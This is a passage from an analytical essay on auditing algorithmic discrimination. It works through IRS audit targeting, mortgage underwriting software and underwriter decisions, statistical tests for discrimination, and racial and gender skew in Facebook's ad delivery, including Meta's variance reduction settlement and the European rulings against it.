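There is a good case for treating the target as part of the model, because a different target produces different software from the same data. The health software's stated purpose was to identify patients with complex health needs, and it underestimated those needs more for Black patients. A hospital could not have corrected the ranking by moving the cut-off, but the manufacturer greatly reduced the problem by changing the target. On this view, the model caused the disparity in the sense that another model the same company could have built would have produced less of it.

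There is also a good case for treating the target as part of the surrounding process. The health software predicted cost about equally well for both races, and a perfect prediction of cost would still have ranked Black patients too low for how ill they were. A hospital could use the same scores to plan its budget without denying anyone care. The harm arises when people use predicted spending to ration help for illness, because for years less money has been spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients.

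This second answer fits the tax case particularly well, because choosing which kinds of non-compliance to pursue is an enforcement policy decision. The high audit rate for EITC claimants dates from a 1997 deal between House Republicans and the Clinton administration. In a letter published by the Treasury Department (2024), an advisory subcommittee says Congress and two oversight bodies later pushed the IRS to audit more EITC claimants. But Elzayn and colleagues point out that Congress does not compel the agency to prioritize overclaimed credits over other underreported tax.

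Both answers are consistent with the retraining results, so it is more useful to report that the target caused the disparity and that a particular organisation chose that target. If the IRS were told only that its model was biased, it might improve the predictions but keep the same target. Even perfect predictions of overclaimed credits would lead it to audit Black claimants almost twice as often as others.

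## Mortgage decisions: software recommendations, loan officers and default rates

In the tax case, software selected most of the audited EITC returns without human review. In US mortgage lending, a program usually recommends whether to approve an application, and an employee of the lender then decides. Lenders report the recommendation and the decision to the government, so researchers with access to those records can measure how much of a racial gap was already present in the recommendations.

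The raw gap in refusal rates is large. In 2018 and 2019, lenders refused about 18% of Black applicants and 8% of white applicants for typical 30-year mortgages.

### The dispute over credit scores

The news organisation The Markup analysed the public part of these records for 2019 (Martinez, 2021, *How We Investigated Racial Disparities in Federal Mortgage Data*). Its regression covered 2.4 million applications for conventional home-purchase loans, which no government agency insures, and controlled for 16 characteristics besides race, including income, loan amount, debt-to-income ratio and the size of the loan relative to the property's value. The Markup found that lenders were 1.8 times as likely to refuse Black applicants as similar white applicants, and 1.4 times as likely to refuse Latino applicants.

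These figures are ratios of odds, which overstate ratios of probabilities. If lenders refuse 10% of white applicants, their odds of refusal are 1 to 9. Multiplying those odds by 1.8 gives a refusal rate of 16.7%, which is 1.67 times as high.

Lenders objected that the analysis left out credit scores, which the government collects but withholds from the public to protect applicants' privacy. According to National Mortgage News' *Report finds racial bias in mortgage AI decisioning, MBA fires back*, the Mortgage Bankers Association said regulators had been clear that denial gaps in these data were not enough by themselves to assess fair lending. The omission matters because the median credit score of white applicants was nearly 60 points higher than that of Black applicants, and lenders cited credit history in 33% of their refusals of Black applicants and 21% of those of white applicants. Martinez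 replied that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had found higher denial rates for people of colour even with credit scores held constant. That suggests credit scores don't explain the whole gap, but it doesn't show how much they do explain.

In *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending*, Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2024) used the confidential records for 2018 and 2019, which include credit scores. Across 9.7 million applications, the gap in denial rates between Black and white applicants was 11.6 percentage points. Controlling only for information that was public before 2018 left a gap of 8.4 points. Adding credit scores reduced it to 5.0 points, so the lenders were right that credit scores mattered a great deal. Adding debts and loan-to-value ratios reduced it further, to 3.2 points.

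The loans most like those in The Markup's sample are home-purchase loans that meet the standards of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-controlled companies that buy mortgages from lenders. For these loans, a gap of 1.5 percentage points remained after the researchers applied all their controls. That gap is small in absolute terms, but it is more than a quarter of the 5.1% refusal rate among all applicants for such loans.

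### Separating the software from the underwriter

A loan officer helps the applicant fill in the form and collect documents but does not make the final decision. The lender enters the details into an automated underwriting system, usually one run by Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac or the Federal Housing Administration. The system predicts the risk of default, checks the rules of the loan programme and makes a recommendation. It can't use race or proxies such as neighbourhood. An underwriter in a separate department then decides. The underwriter may refuse an application that the software accepted, for instance because the applicant's income could not be confirmed. The underwriter may also approve one that it rejected, for instance if the applicant had a good explanation for an old missed payment.

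Bhutta and colleagues studied nearly nine million applications that had gone through one of the three main systems. They measured the gap between Black and white applicants in the lenders' decisions and in the software's recommendations, in percentage points:

| What the researchers held fixed | Gap in lenders' refusals | Gap in software rejections |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9.1 | 8.5 |
| The software's recommendation | 4.3 | – |
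| Credit score, debts, income, loan details, county, month and lender (plus the recommendation, for lenders' refusals) | 2.0 | 1.5 |

Holding the software's recommendation fixed removes 4.8 points of the 9.1-point gap, so by this measure the software accounts for about half of it. A calculation from how lenders used the software gives a similar figure. They refused 60% of the applications it rejected and 7% of those it accepted, so a rejection raised the chance of refusal by about 53 points. The software rejected Black applicants 8.5 points more often than white applicants, and 53% of 8.5 points is about 4.5 points.

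The software looks more important if we compare what lenders did with what would have happened had they followed every recommendation. The gap would have been 8.5 points instead of 9.1, so taking the decision away from underwriters would hardly have narrowed it. Refusals would have fallen from 18% to 14% for Black applicants, but white applicants would have benefited almost as much, with refusals falling from 8% to 5%. This alternative is slightly unrealistic, since somebody still has to confirm the applicant's income and value the house.

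The 4.3 points that remain after holding the software's recommendation fixed come from underwriters departing from it. Among applications that the software accepted, underwriters refused Black applicants 5.0 points more often than white applicants. Many lenders set stricter requirements than the software does, such as a higher minimum credit score, and Black applicants fall short of them more often. With the full set of controls, the gap was 1.8 points among applications the software accepted. It was 3.0 points among those it rejected, because underwriters were more willing to overrule a rejection when the applicant was white.

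These controls also shrink the gap in the software's recommendations, from 8.5 points to 1.5. Since the software does not use race, the remaining 1.5 points must come from information that it had but the researchers lacked, such as the applicant's savings.

These findings do not rule out a problem with the software, because Bhutta and colleagues looked only for disparate treatment, the use of race itself. They did not ask whether another system could predict default as well with a smaller gap. During the study period, for example, Fannie Mae's system ignored rent payments, so someone who had rarely borrowed money got no benefit from ten years of paying rent on time. Fannie Mae has since added rent payments to the system.

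### The last two points

Bhutta and colleagues argue that the remaining 2.0 points overstate discrimination by lenders. They contrast this figure with the unexplained gap of about 8 points in a study of Boston in the early 1990s, which also had detailed financial information. As part of their argument, they take the software's unexplained 1.5 points as evidence that Black applicants look riskier on factors the researchers could not observe. Lenders with tougher standards on those factors would refuse more Black applicants even if they ignored race.

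To test this, the researchers measured how strict each of the 100 largest lenders was with white applicants of a given financial profile. Stricter lenders had larger unexplained gaps, with a correlation of 0.63 for Black applicants. The gap averaged 0.7 points in the most lenient third of lenders and 3.8 points in the strictest third. Loans from stricter lenders also went unpaid less often, which suggests their extra requirements reduced risk.

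The correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because proportional discrimination would also produce it. If every lender refused Black applicants 20% more often than identical white applicants, a lender that refused 5% of white applicants would have a gap of 1 percentage point, and one that refused 20% would have a gap of 4 points. The study's averages fit this pattern fairly well. With the overall white refusal rate of 8% as the baseline, the lenient third would refuse about 4.5% of white applicants and the strict third about 17.6%. The gap would then be about a sixth of the white rate in the lenient third and about a fifth in the strict third.

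Hidden risk is also a weaker explanation for the results for other groups. With full controls, the software rejected Asian applicants only 0.2 points more often than white applicants, but lenders refused them 1.4 points more often. Lenders often attributed these extra refusals to incomplete applications or information they could not verify. Such problems may be genuine, but they may also result from poor service. If loan officers give Black and Asian applicants less help, the lender is partly responsible for their incomplete applications. In a survey of people who had obtained mortgages, Black borrowers were almost 10 points more likely than similar white borrowers to have had to redo paperwork because of processing delays.

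The unexplained gap for Black applicants was 1.9 points larger at online "fintech" lenders, which automate more of the process, than at other lenders. Bhutta and colleagues take this as a sign that prejudiced employees are not the main cause, though fintech lenders also refused more applicants of every race.

### Controls that hide discrimination

The argument about credit scores concerns only one of the two mistakes an auditor can make in a regression audit. *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2018) describes both. Omitted-variable bias arises when the auditor leaves out a legitimate factor that differs between groups, which usually makes discrimination look larger than it is. Included-variable bias arises when the auditor controls for a factor that the lender had no good reason to use, or that itself reflects discrimination,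 which makes discrimination look smaller or disappear.

The second mistake can mislead badly. An example is the invented bank from the discussion of COMPAS, which ignores credit records and lends to everyone in Westside but nobody in mostly Black Eastside.

| Applicants compared | Black applicants approved | White applicants approved |
|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 20% | 80% |
| Eastside only | 0% | 0% |
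| Westside only | 100% | 100% |
| Clean credit record only | 29% | 86% |
| Other credit records only | 9% | 62% |

Because the bank excludes Black applicants by neighbourhood, an auditor who controls for neighbourhood finds no racial gap, while one who compares people with the same credit record finds a gap of more than 50 points. The Markup's regression had a mild version of this problem. It controlled for the white share of the population in the property's neighbourhood, which would have partly hidden any tendency to refuse loans in Black neighbourhoods. Critics focused on the variable it left out, but including this one could have biased the result in the opposite direction.

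Controlling for the inputs to a mortgage decision can hide unfairness, and this problem is worse when software makes the decision. If a program does not use race and an auditor controls for every input it does use, the measured racial gap will always be zero, however unfair the inputs are. *Measuring Fairness*, a paper on US mortgages, argues that the shift to algorithmic underwriting has made some traditional ways of measuring fairness difficult to use. The right controls also depend on whether a study is examining the underwriters or the software. Holding the software's recommendation fixed is sensible in a study of underwriters, but in a study of the software it would remove what is being studied.

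Jung and colleagues propose controlling for risk alone. The analyst first uses all the available information, including race, to estimate each person's risk. The analyst then fits

log odds of refusal = θ × (1 if Black, 0 if white) + g(estimated risk)

where g is a flexible curve and θ measures the disparity between people of equal risk. Neighbourhood then counts only as far as it predicts default. The last step is to calculate how strong an unrecorded factor would have to be to change the conclusion. In 2.2 million police stops in New York City, this method found larger racial disparities in searches for weapons than an ordinary regression with every available control. The method is harder to apply to loans, because nobody learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

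New York's investigation of the Apple Card shows how much a favourable finding can depend on the characteristics it controls for. In 2019, customers complained that women were getting far lower credit limits than their husbands despite sharing their finances. In March 2021, the state's Department of Financial Services reported finding no unlawful discrimination by Goldman Sachs, which issued the card. It had analysed nearly 400,000 applications and found that men and women with similar credit characteristics had similar results.

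This settles the complaint only if those characteristics are fair measures. Suppose a couple's mortgage and oldest credit card are in the husband's name. His wife has helped to repay both for years, but her credit file is shorter and the bank gives her a lower limit. If the auditor compares her with men whose files are equally short, the auditor will find no gap. The finding is good evidence that Goldman Sachs did not treat women worse than men with the same file, but it is weak evidence that the files measured wives' and husbands' creditworthiness equally well. *Testing discrimination in practice* warns against treating a passed fairness test as proof that a system is fair.

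### A causal decomposition for New York

*Decomposing Discrimination* (Rajamanickam, 2026) applies the direct and indirect effects described earlier to 2022 data on 89,465 applications for conventional home-purchase mortgages in New York State. Lenders refused 17.0% of Black applicants and 9.5% of white applicants. Based on a sample of 30,000 applications, the paper estimates the total effect of race at 7.9 percentage points, of which 1.9 are direct and 6.1 run through debt, credit score, income and loan-to-value ratio (the parts don't sum exactly because of rounding). The estimate of the direct effect is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.1 to 3.6 points.

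The credit scores in this analysis are a serious weakness. The public data do not include them, so the paper infers approved applicants' scores from their interest rates and refused applicants' scores from the stated reasons for refusal. Because the inferred scores depend on the lender's decision, they cannot reliably explain it. If a lender refuses a Black applicant with an excellent record because of her race and gives "credit history" as the reason, the analysis will assign her a low credit score and compare her with white applicants who also appear to have low scores. The discrimination will then count as an indirect effect of race through creditworthiness.

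The paper also says its method works even if hidden factors, such as inherited wealth, affect both an applicant's finances and the lender's decision. But its proof treats the refusal rate among people with a certain level of debt as the rate that would result if applicants were given that much debt, which is valid only if there are no such hidden factors. If white applicants have more savings than Black applicants with the same debt, for example, the difference in savings could look like a direct effect of race, just as missing questionnaire answers could in the COMPAS data.

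Rajamanickam calls the 1.9 points a conservative lower bound on direct discrimination, while Bhutta and colleagues say their figure of 2.0 points overstates it. Their reading is better supported, because the software's recommendations provide independent evidence of hidden differences in risk. Rajamanickam's lower bound relies on Jensen's inequality, a theorem that requires a curve to bend in a particular direction. The paper assumes only that greater financial distress never makes refusal less likely, which doesn't guarantee that bend.

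The public data contain only the lender's final decision, although the paper's subtitle refers to "AI-driven credit decisions". Even a perfect decomposition of these data could not separate the software's contribution from the underwriter's.

### Comparing default rates

The economist Gary Becker proposed the outcome test, which needs no control variables. If a lender holds Black applicants to a higher standard, the Black borrowers it approves should default less often than its white borrowers. Researchers have applied the test to lending, hiring, publishing and police searches.

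Like the false positive rate, the test has the problem of infra-marginality, because a default rate also counts borrowers who were never close to being refused. Suppose a bank receives 1,000 applications from each group and can estimate each applicant's risk of default exactly.

| Risk of default | White applicants | Black applicants |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 500 | 200 |
| 5% | 200 | 200 |
| 8% | 100 | 200 |
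| 20% | 200 | 400 |

The next table compares three lending policies. Under all three, the bank approves white applicants whose risk is below 10%, but its limit for Black applicants varies.

| Limit for Black applicants | White applicants approved | White default rate | Black applicants approved | Black default rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (equal treatment) | 800 | 3.5% | 600 | 5.0% |
| 6% | 800 | 3.5% | 400 | 3.5% |
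| 3% | 800 | 3.5% | 200 | 2.0% |

Under equal treatment, white borrowers default less often, so the outcome test wrongly suggests that the bank discriminates against white applicants. When the bank sets a 6% risk limit for Black applicants only, it refuses 200 who have an 8% risk while approving white applicants with the same risk. Yet the two groups' default rates are identical, so the test misses the discrimination. It detects discrimination only under the harshest policy.

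Bhutta and colleagues point out that a mortgage's default risk may be a poor measure of its profit to the lender, because the government guarantees many loans against default and borrowers of different races repay early at different rates. They add that outcome tests are designed to detect prejudice, not every use of race. A lender that used race to predict default accurately, and then applied the same risk limit to everyone, would be breaking the law but would still pass a perfect outcome test.

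### Marginal, threshold and combined tests

One way to repair the outcome test is to compare only the borrowers whom the lender almost refused. In the invented bank, the riskiest approved borrowers in both groups have an 8% risk under equal treatment. When the limit for Black applicants is 6%, the riskiest approved borrowers have a risk of 8% if they are white and 5% if they are Black, so the comparison correctly reveals the double standard.

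With human decision-makers, researchers can find these marginal borrowers if applications go to underwriters more or less at random. Suppose a strict underwriter approves 580 out of 1,000 applications and 29 of those borrowers default. A lenient underwriter approves 620 out of another 1,000, and 33 default. Then

default rate at the margin = extra defaults ÷ extra approvals = (33 − 29) ÷ (620 − 580) = 10%

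although only about 5% of each underwriter's borrowers default. The researcher repeats the calculation for each race and compares the results. This requires a record of who decided each case, and it assumes that the lenient underwriter would approve everyone the strict one would. Bhutta and colleagues could not use such a method because they lacked repayment data broken down by lender and race. With software, an analyst who has the scores can simply look at borrowers just inside the cut-off.

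Threshold tests instead use a statistical model to estimate each group's risk distribution and the lender's limit together. They do not need random assignment, but their results depend on assumptions about the shape of those distributions. Suppose the bank approves 400 of 1,000 Black applicants and 3.5% of them default. These figures are consistent with the table above and a limit of 6%. They are also consistent with a limit of 10%, the same as for white applicants, if 400 applicants each have a 3.5% risk and the other 600 each have a 20% risk. The bank discriminates only in the first case, so whether the test finds discrimination depends entirely on the model's assumptions. Jung and colleagues also note that carrying out the test properly takes considerable statistical knowledge.

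Gaebler and Goel (2025), in *A simple, statistically robust test of discrimination*, combine approval rates with outcomes. Their test indicates discrimination against a group only if the lender approves its members less often and those it approves repay more often. Let R be an applicant's probability of repaying given everything the lender knows, and suppose the lender approves an applicant if R is at least t, a minimum that may differ by race. If

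P(approved | Black) < P(approved | white), and

P(repays | approved, Black) > P(repays | approved, white)

then the minimum for Black applicants is higher than the minimum for white applicants.

This holds if the share of applicants who are Black either never falls or never rises as R increases. Suppose the lender does not hold Black applicants to a higher minimum. If Black applicants are the safer group, they must be approved at least as often as white applicants, so the first condition fails. If they are the riskier group, those approved can't repay more often than approved white applicants, so the second condition fails. Both conditions can therefore hold only if the minimum for Black applicants is higher.

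The invented bank satisfies the assumption, and the combined test never wrongly finds discrimination there. Under equal treatment, the test is inconclusive because approval rates suggest discrimination against Black applicants while default rates suggest discrimination against white applicants. When the limit for Black applicants is 6%, the test is again inconclusive and misses real discrimination. When the limit is 3%, both measures indicate discrimination against the same group, and the test correctly finds a double standard.

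The test can give a wrong result if lenders can judge risk much more precisely in one group than in the other. Gaebler and Goel (2024), in a preprint of the same study, give an example in which a lender requires a 50% chance of repayment from everyone. It approves 50% of one group, of whom 62% repay, and 38% of the other, of whom 67% repay. The test wrongly indicates discrimination against the second group because that group has more applicants who are clearly good or clearly bad risks. This could matter in lending if credit records are less informative for some groups than for others.

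The two researchers found that their assumption held approximately in four datasets, including one from an online lender, although that lender knew repayment outcomes only for people who received loans. In simulations based on these data, the combined test was nearly always right when it indicated discrimination. They then applied it to 2.8 million police stops by 56 Californian agencies, where searching a group on weaker evidence is the sign of discrimination. The combined test indicated that 33 agencies discriminated against Black people. The ordinary outcome test suggested that about a third of the agencies discriminated against white people, which conflicts with most other research on police searches.

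*Bias at the Borderline* (2026), a study of peer review inspired by the combined test, notes that the theorem behind the test applies only to unadjusted decision rates and to the outcome the decision-maker cares about. A mortgage analyst therefore couldn't rely on its guarantee when combining default rates with the adjusted 2.0-point gap. The test is also more often inconclusive when the groups differ greatly in risk, and Black mortgage applicants' credit scores are on average about 40 points lower than white applicants'.

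A positive result would not show whether the software or the underwriter was responsible. Gaebler and Goel explain that a lender can apply a double standard by accident if its model underestimates one group's chance of repaying and the lender uses the same cut-off for everyone. Researchers could examine the software's role by running the test on its recommendations instead of the final decisions. Lenders approved about 93% of the applications the software accepted, so repayment records should exist for most of them. The results would still be somewhat distorted, because underwriters refused a larger share of the Black applicants the software had accepted, and nobody knows whether those people would have repaid.

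## Facebook job advertisements: separating delivery software from targeting and budgets

Mortgage lenders record every application, including those they refuse, but outsiders have no such record for job advertisements. People don't know which advertisements they missed, and only the platform has data on who could have seen them. Researchers have therefore bought their own advertisements, changed one thing at a time and looked at who received them. Most of this work concerns Facebook, whose parent company is now called Meta.

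### How an advertisement reaches a person

Suppose the lift company moves its job advertisement from the trade forum to Facebook. It supplies text and a picture, chooses an audience (say, all adults in one state) and sets a budget. It also picks an objective, such as showing the advertisement to as many people as possible ("reach") or getting as many people as possible to act on it ("conversion"). Facebook does the rest. Whenever someone in the audience opens the site, Facebook runs an auction among the advertisers who want to reach that person, and it usually sets the lift company's bid itself. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula that decides the winner:

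total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score

The estimated action rate is the software's prediction of how likely this person is to do what the advertiser wants, such as click the ad. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the lift company bids 200 cents per click and its quality score is worth 1 cent.

| Person | Predicted chance of a click | Lift company's total value | Best rival's total value | Sees the job? |
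|---|---|---|---|---|
| A man | 2% | 5 cents | 4 cents | Yes |
| A woman the software thinks is less interested | 1% | 3 cents | 4 cents | No |
| A woman whom a cosmetics firm also wants to reach | 2% | 5 cents | 6 cents | No |

The company's report would show only that the advertisement went mostly to men. That could have happened because the company targeted men, because fewer women were online that day, or because women ignored the advertisement at first and the software learned from that.

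### The price of reaching women

For *Algorithmic Bias?* (2019), Lambrecht and Tucker ran an advertisement reading "Information about STEM careers" (science, technology, engineering and maths) in 191 countries. Facebook displayed it 2.53 million times to men and 1.98 million times to women. Targeting could not explain this gap, because they had targeted men and women over 18 alike. The gap was widest at ages 35 to 44, where Facebook displayed the advertisement 45% more often to men than to women.

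They then looked for evidence of the other explanations. Women used Facebook more than men did, so a shortage of women online was unlikely to explain the gap. The gap was also not clearly related to women's schooling, employment or legal equality in each country. This test was weak because the World Bank figures were missing for more than half the countries, and the analysis grouped those countries with the ones that scored low.

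They favoured price as the explanation. Facebook's suggested bids averaged 45 cents and were about 5 cents higher for women than for men, with a difference of roughly 10 to 12 cents for women aged 25 to 44. Advertisers might pay more to reach women because they are more likely to buy. In data from an online retailer, women who clicked on its advertisements were more likely than men to put something in their basket. With the same maximum bid for everyone, the careers advertisement would lose more of the auctions for women. Similar advertisements on Google's display network, Instagram and Twitter also went mostly to men.

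Women who saw the careers advertisement on Facebook clicked on it more often than men did (0.167% against 0.131%). Lambrecht and Tucker took this to rule out the possibility that the software had learned that women were less interested. But comparing click rates has the same infra-marginality problem as comparing default rates. In the invented auction, the lift company beats a 4-cent rival if the predicted chance of a click is above 1.5%, and a 6-cent rival only if it is above 2.5%. The women who see the advertisement are then the most interested ones, so they will click more often than the men even if the sexes are equally interested overall. The higher click rate is consistent with a higher price for women, but also with software that underestimates women's interest.

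Lambrecht and Tucker call their evidence on price "suggestive rather than conclusive" because they could not observe how Facebook's algorithm worked. *Discrimination through optimization* (Ali, Korolova and colleagues, 2019) tested the idea directly by running the same advertisement with daily budgets from $1 to $50. The smallest budgets reached audiences that were more than 55% men, and the largest reached audiences that were less than 45% men. Only the budget differed, so a small budget can reduce the share of women in an advertisement's audience even if the advertiser wants to reach everyone.

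### A picture that only software could see

Ali and colleagues held the budget fixed and tested whether the software also reacts to an advertisement's content. They ran a bodybuilding advertisement and a cosmetics advertisement at the same time, targeted at equivalent audiences of adults of both sexes. Both faced the same market for men's and women's attention, so prices could not explain a difference in who saw them. The bodybuilding advertisement reached an audience that was more than 75% men, and the cosmetics advertisement reached one that was more than 90% women.

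Most of the difference came from the picture. With a blank image and only a link, the audiences were 48% and 40% men. Adding the text or headline changed little, but adding the picture brought back the large gap. When the researchers swapped the pictures about six and a half hours into a run, the audiences almost completely reversed within an hour. The rates at which men and women clicked did not change significantly, so users' responses to the swap probably did not cause the reversal.

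Users might still have influenced delivery in some way that click rates didn't capture. To rule this out, Ali and colleagues took ten pictures, five stereotypically interesting to men and five to women, and made a 98% transparent copy of each. A person looking at a copy saw a white square, but the image file still contained the picture. The researchers ran ads with the ten originals, the ten copies and five blank images, using the same text, link and budget for each.

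The nearly invisible pictures produced the same skew as the visible ones. When the target audience was all US adults, the "male" pictures went to audiences that were about 58% men and the "female" pictures to audiences that were about 44% men. In a smaller audience built from random phone numbers, the figures were 43% and 39%. People could not have reacted to a difference they couldn't see, so Facebook's software must have classified the pictures and used the result to choose who was shown each ad.

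This is probably the clearest isolation of a software effect in the cases so far, but it separates the software's classification only from users' reactions to these particular advertisements. Facebook uses records of how people responded to earlier advertisements to help decide who sees new ones. The software may well have learned from users that men click on certain pictures, then used that pattern to deliver the new picture before anyone had seen it.

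Ali and colleagues also advertised eleven types of job, each with five different pictures, and targeted the same audience every time. The people who were shown the lumber advertisements were over 90% men and over 70% white, while those shown the janitor advertisements were over 65% women and over 75% Black.

Facebook reports the region of the people who see an advertisement but not their race. The researchers uploaded a list of North Carolina voters with white people from some regions and Black people from others, so they could infer a viewer's race from their region. For housing advertisements, they repeated the test with the regions reversed, and the Black share of the audience still ranged from 51% to over 72% depending on the property. They did not reverse the regions for job advertisements, so some of the racial gap there could reflect regional differences in interest in particular jobs.

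### Jobs with the same requirements

Facebook could reply that more men than women are qualified to be lumberjacks. US employment law allows advertisers to prefer people with qualifications that a job really requires, so a skew that followed those qualifications might be lawful. *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2021) controls for qualifications by pairing real vacancies with similar requirements at employers with different proportions of men and women. For example, driving for the pizza chain Domino's takes much the same skills as driving for the grocery service Instacart, but 98% of Domino's drivers are men and more than half of Instacart's are women.

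If the software responds only to qualifications, the two advertisements should reach the same proportion of women. If it has learned who usually does each job, more women should see the Instacart one. The researchers ran both at once to the same audience, with neutral pictures and a $50 budget for each, and tested the difference with

Z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[s(1 − s)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

where s₁ and s₂ are the women's shares of the two audiences, s is their share of both combined, and n₁ and n₂ are the audience sizes. A Z above 1.96 is statistically significant. In one trial on LinkedIn, for example, women were 232 of the 426 people known to have seen the Instacart advertisement and 233 of the 474 for Domino's. The shares are 54% and 49%, and Z is 1.59, so chance could explain the gap.

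The table shows how many of three trials found a significant skew for each pair. On Facebook, the researchers tried both objectives.

| Job and employers | Facebook, conversion | Facebook, reach | LinkedIn, conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver: Domino's and Instacart | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Software engineer: Nvidia and Netflix | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Sales associate: a car dealer and a jeweller | 3 | 2 | 1 |

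On Facebook, the skew under the conversion objective, which seeks applicants, matched the existing workforces every time. More women saw the advertisements for Instacart, Netflix and the jeweller. Women hold 35% of technical jobs at Netflix, compared with perhaps 14% at Nvidia. The gaps were smaller but still present under the reach objective, which seeks only to reach as many people as possible. An advertiser's choice to seek applicants may therefore add to the skew, but it does not account for all of it.

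The LinkedIn results are reassuring but weaker than they look. The one significant result barely met the threshold for significance, and nine tests at that threshold have a 37% chance of producing at least one false positive. But with audiences as small as those in the worked example, a gap of less than about 6.5 percentage points would not have been significant. LinkedIn also hides viewers' locations in places where very few people saw the advertisement. Since the researchers used location to infer sex, they could not classify 31% to 44% of viewers in the trials for which they give figures.

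The jobs in each pair have matching requirements, but they differ in other ways that might matter to jobseekers. Instacart drivers may have more flexible hours, and some people would rather sell jewellery than cars. The experiment therefore shows that qualifications do not explain Facebook's skew, but not how much of the skew reflects real differences in what men and women want.

### For-profit and public colleges

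Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2024), in *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads*, applied the same idea to race. Black students make up 25% of students at US for-profit colleges and 14% at public ones. The researchers paired three for-profit colleges with three public colleges that also offered online degrees and were not very selective. They advertised each pair twice with neutral pictures, swapping the regions the second time.

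The for-profit college's advertisement reached a larger share of Black users in all six tests, and the difference was significant in five. Pictures from the colleges' real advertising, which showed a Black student for the for-profit college and a white student for the public one, increased the skew. For Strayer University and Colorado State, for example, it rose from 7 percentage points in one neutral test to 11 with these pictures. The researchers also tested three private universities that had drawn legal scrutiny over their marketing or recruitment. In one test, the audience for DeVry University's advertisement was 52% Black, compared with 44% for Colorado State's.

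The group that sees for-profit college advertisements more often may be worse off for it. The study cites research finding that students at these colleges default on loans more often and earn less than comparable students elsewhere. An impact ratio would still count the extra exposure as an advantage for Black users.

The colleges in a pair differ in more than the racial mix of their students. The researchers acknowledge that family ties to former students and familiarity with a college's name could also affect how relevant an advertisement is to someone. They tried to limit these effects by choosing non-elite colleges and advertising them in a state where none of them is based.

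### What Meta changed after 2022

The US Justice Department sued Meta over discrimination in housing advertisements and settled in 2022. Meta agreed to build a "variance reduction system", which checks who is seeing a housing advertisement and adjusts the bids while the advertisement runs. If men are seeing too many of the displays, the system lowers bids for people similar to those who have seen the advertisement or raises bids for others. The system doesn't receive any individual's sex or race, but *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) points out that if the system works, the result is the same as if it did. Meta voluntarily extended the system to advertisements for jobs and credit.

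The settlement measures success by comparing two sets of shares. A group's eligible ratio is its share of all the advertisements that the target audience saw on Meta's platforms in the previous 30 days. Its delivery ratio is its share of the displays of this advertisement. Then

variance = ½ × Σ |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|, summed over the groups

If men and women each have an eligible ratio of 50%, and the advertisement goes 40% to men and 60% to women, the variance is ½ × (10% + 10%) = 10%. Among housing advertisements with at least 1,000 displays, Meta must keep the variance at or below 10% in 91.7% of advertisements for sex and 81.0% for race. Meta estimates race from surnames and postcodes. An outside reviewer checks the arithmetic but relies on totals that Meta supplies and runs no advertisements of its own.

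Imana and colleagues found gaps in these terms in a 2025 evaluation. Variance is based on displays rather than people, so an advertisement that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times has a variance of zero if the eligible audience is half men and half women. The targets also count every advertisement equally, whatever its size. In a sample of political advertisements, which the researchers used because Meta publishes data on them, the largest 19% accounted for 79% of all displays. Meta could in principle leave the largest advertisements uncorrected and still meet its target for race.

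To test the system, the researchers ran the same advertisements with and without a "housing" label, which switches the system on. None of the advertisements was for housing, because Meta requires real housing advertisements to carry the label. The variance for race was above 10% in all 18 tests without the system. With the system, it was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. These figures make the system look somewhat better than it is, because the researchers didn't know Meta's eligible ratios and estimated them from the average audience of the advertisements that the system had adjusted.

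They also tried the "employment" label, using an advertisement for a hair product that Facebook tends to show to Black women.

| Label | Black share of the audience |
|---|---|
| None | 60–65% |
| Employment or credit | 55–60% |
| Housing | 43–44% |

This comparison doesn't depend on the estimated ratios. It suggests that the voluntary version does much less than the one the settlement requires, but it covers only three audiences and one product, which was not a job.

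Across 36 pairs of advertisements, switching on the variance reduction system reduced the number of people reached by about 10% and raised the cost of reaching each person by 12%. When the researchers instead split a $20 budget into four $5 campaigns, one each for Black men, Black women, white men and white women, they generally reached more people in every group than with the system. Meta could split budgets this way on employers' behalf, but employers can't easily do it themselves because Facebook rejects job advertisements aimed at one sex, as Lambrecht and Tucker discovered when they tried to correct their own skew.

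The variance reduction system corrects a skew without identifying its cause. It offsets skew from rival bids as well as from the software's predictions, so a low variance doesn't show that the predictions have improved.

### European rulings and Meta's defence

On 18 February 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Meta's Irish subsidiary had indirectly discriminated by sex in showing job advertisements to Dutch Facebook users (described in MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*). Indirect discrimination is the European counterpart of disparate impact. The campaign group Global Witness had run advertisements in six countries and found that Facebook showed mechanics' jobs mostly to men and preschool teaching jobs mostly to women. *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*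 (Dotto, 2025) reports that the institute said Meta should have monitored its algorithm and adjusted it to prevent this.

The Global Witness evidence is incomplete by the standard of the paired vacancies, since more men than women are trained as mechanics. But the institute did not require the complainants to rule out every other explanation. According to the news site KVIA, it found that Meta had failed to show that its algorithm did not discriminate. Putting the burden of proof on Meta seems sensible, because only Meta has the data to separate qualifications from the other causes.

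France's Defender of Rights, an independent watchdog, reached a similar conclusion on 10 October 2025. It called Facebook's treatment of job advertisements indirect sex discrimination and recommended that Meta make their delivery non-discriminatory. Meta rejected the ruling, according to LexisNexis' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm*.

The Equal Rights Center, a civil rights group, sued Meta in February 2025 under District of Columbia law. The *ERC v. Meta Complaint* (2025) alleges that Meta steers information to users by race and attributes this to the data Meta collects, including data from other companies' websites. The allegations are not court findings, and the case does not depend on the housing settlement.

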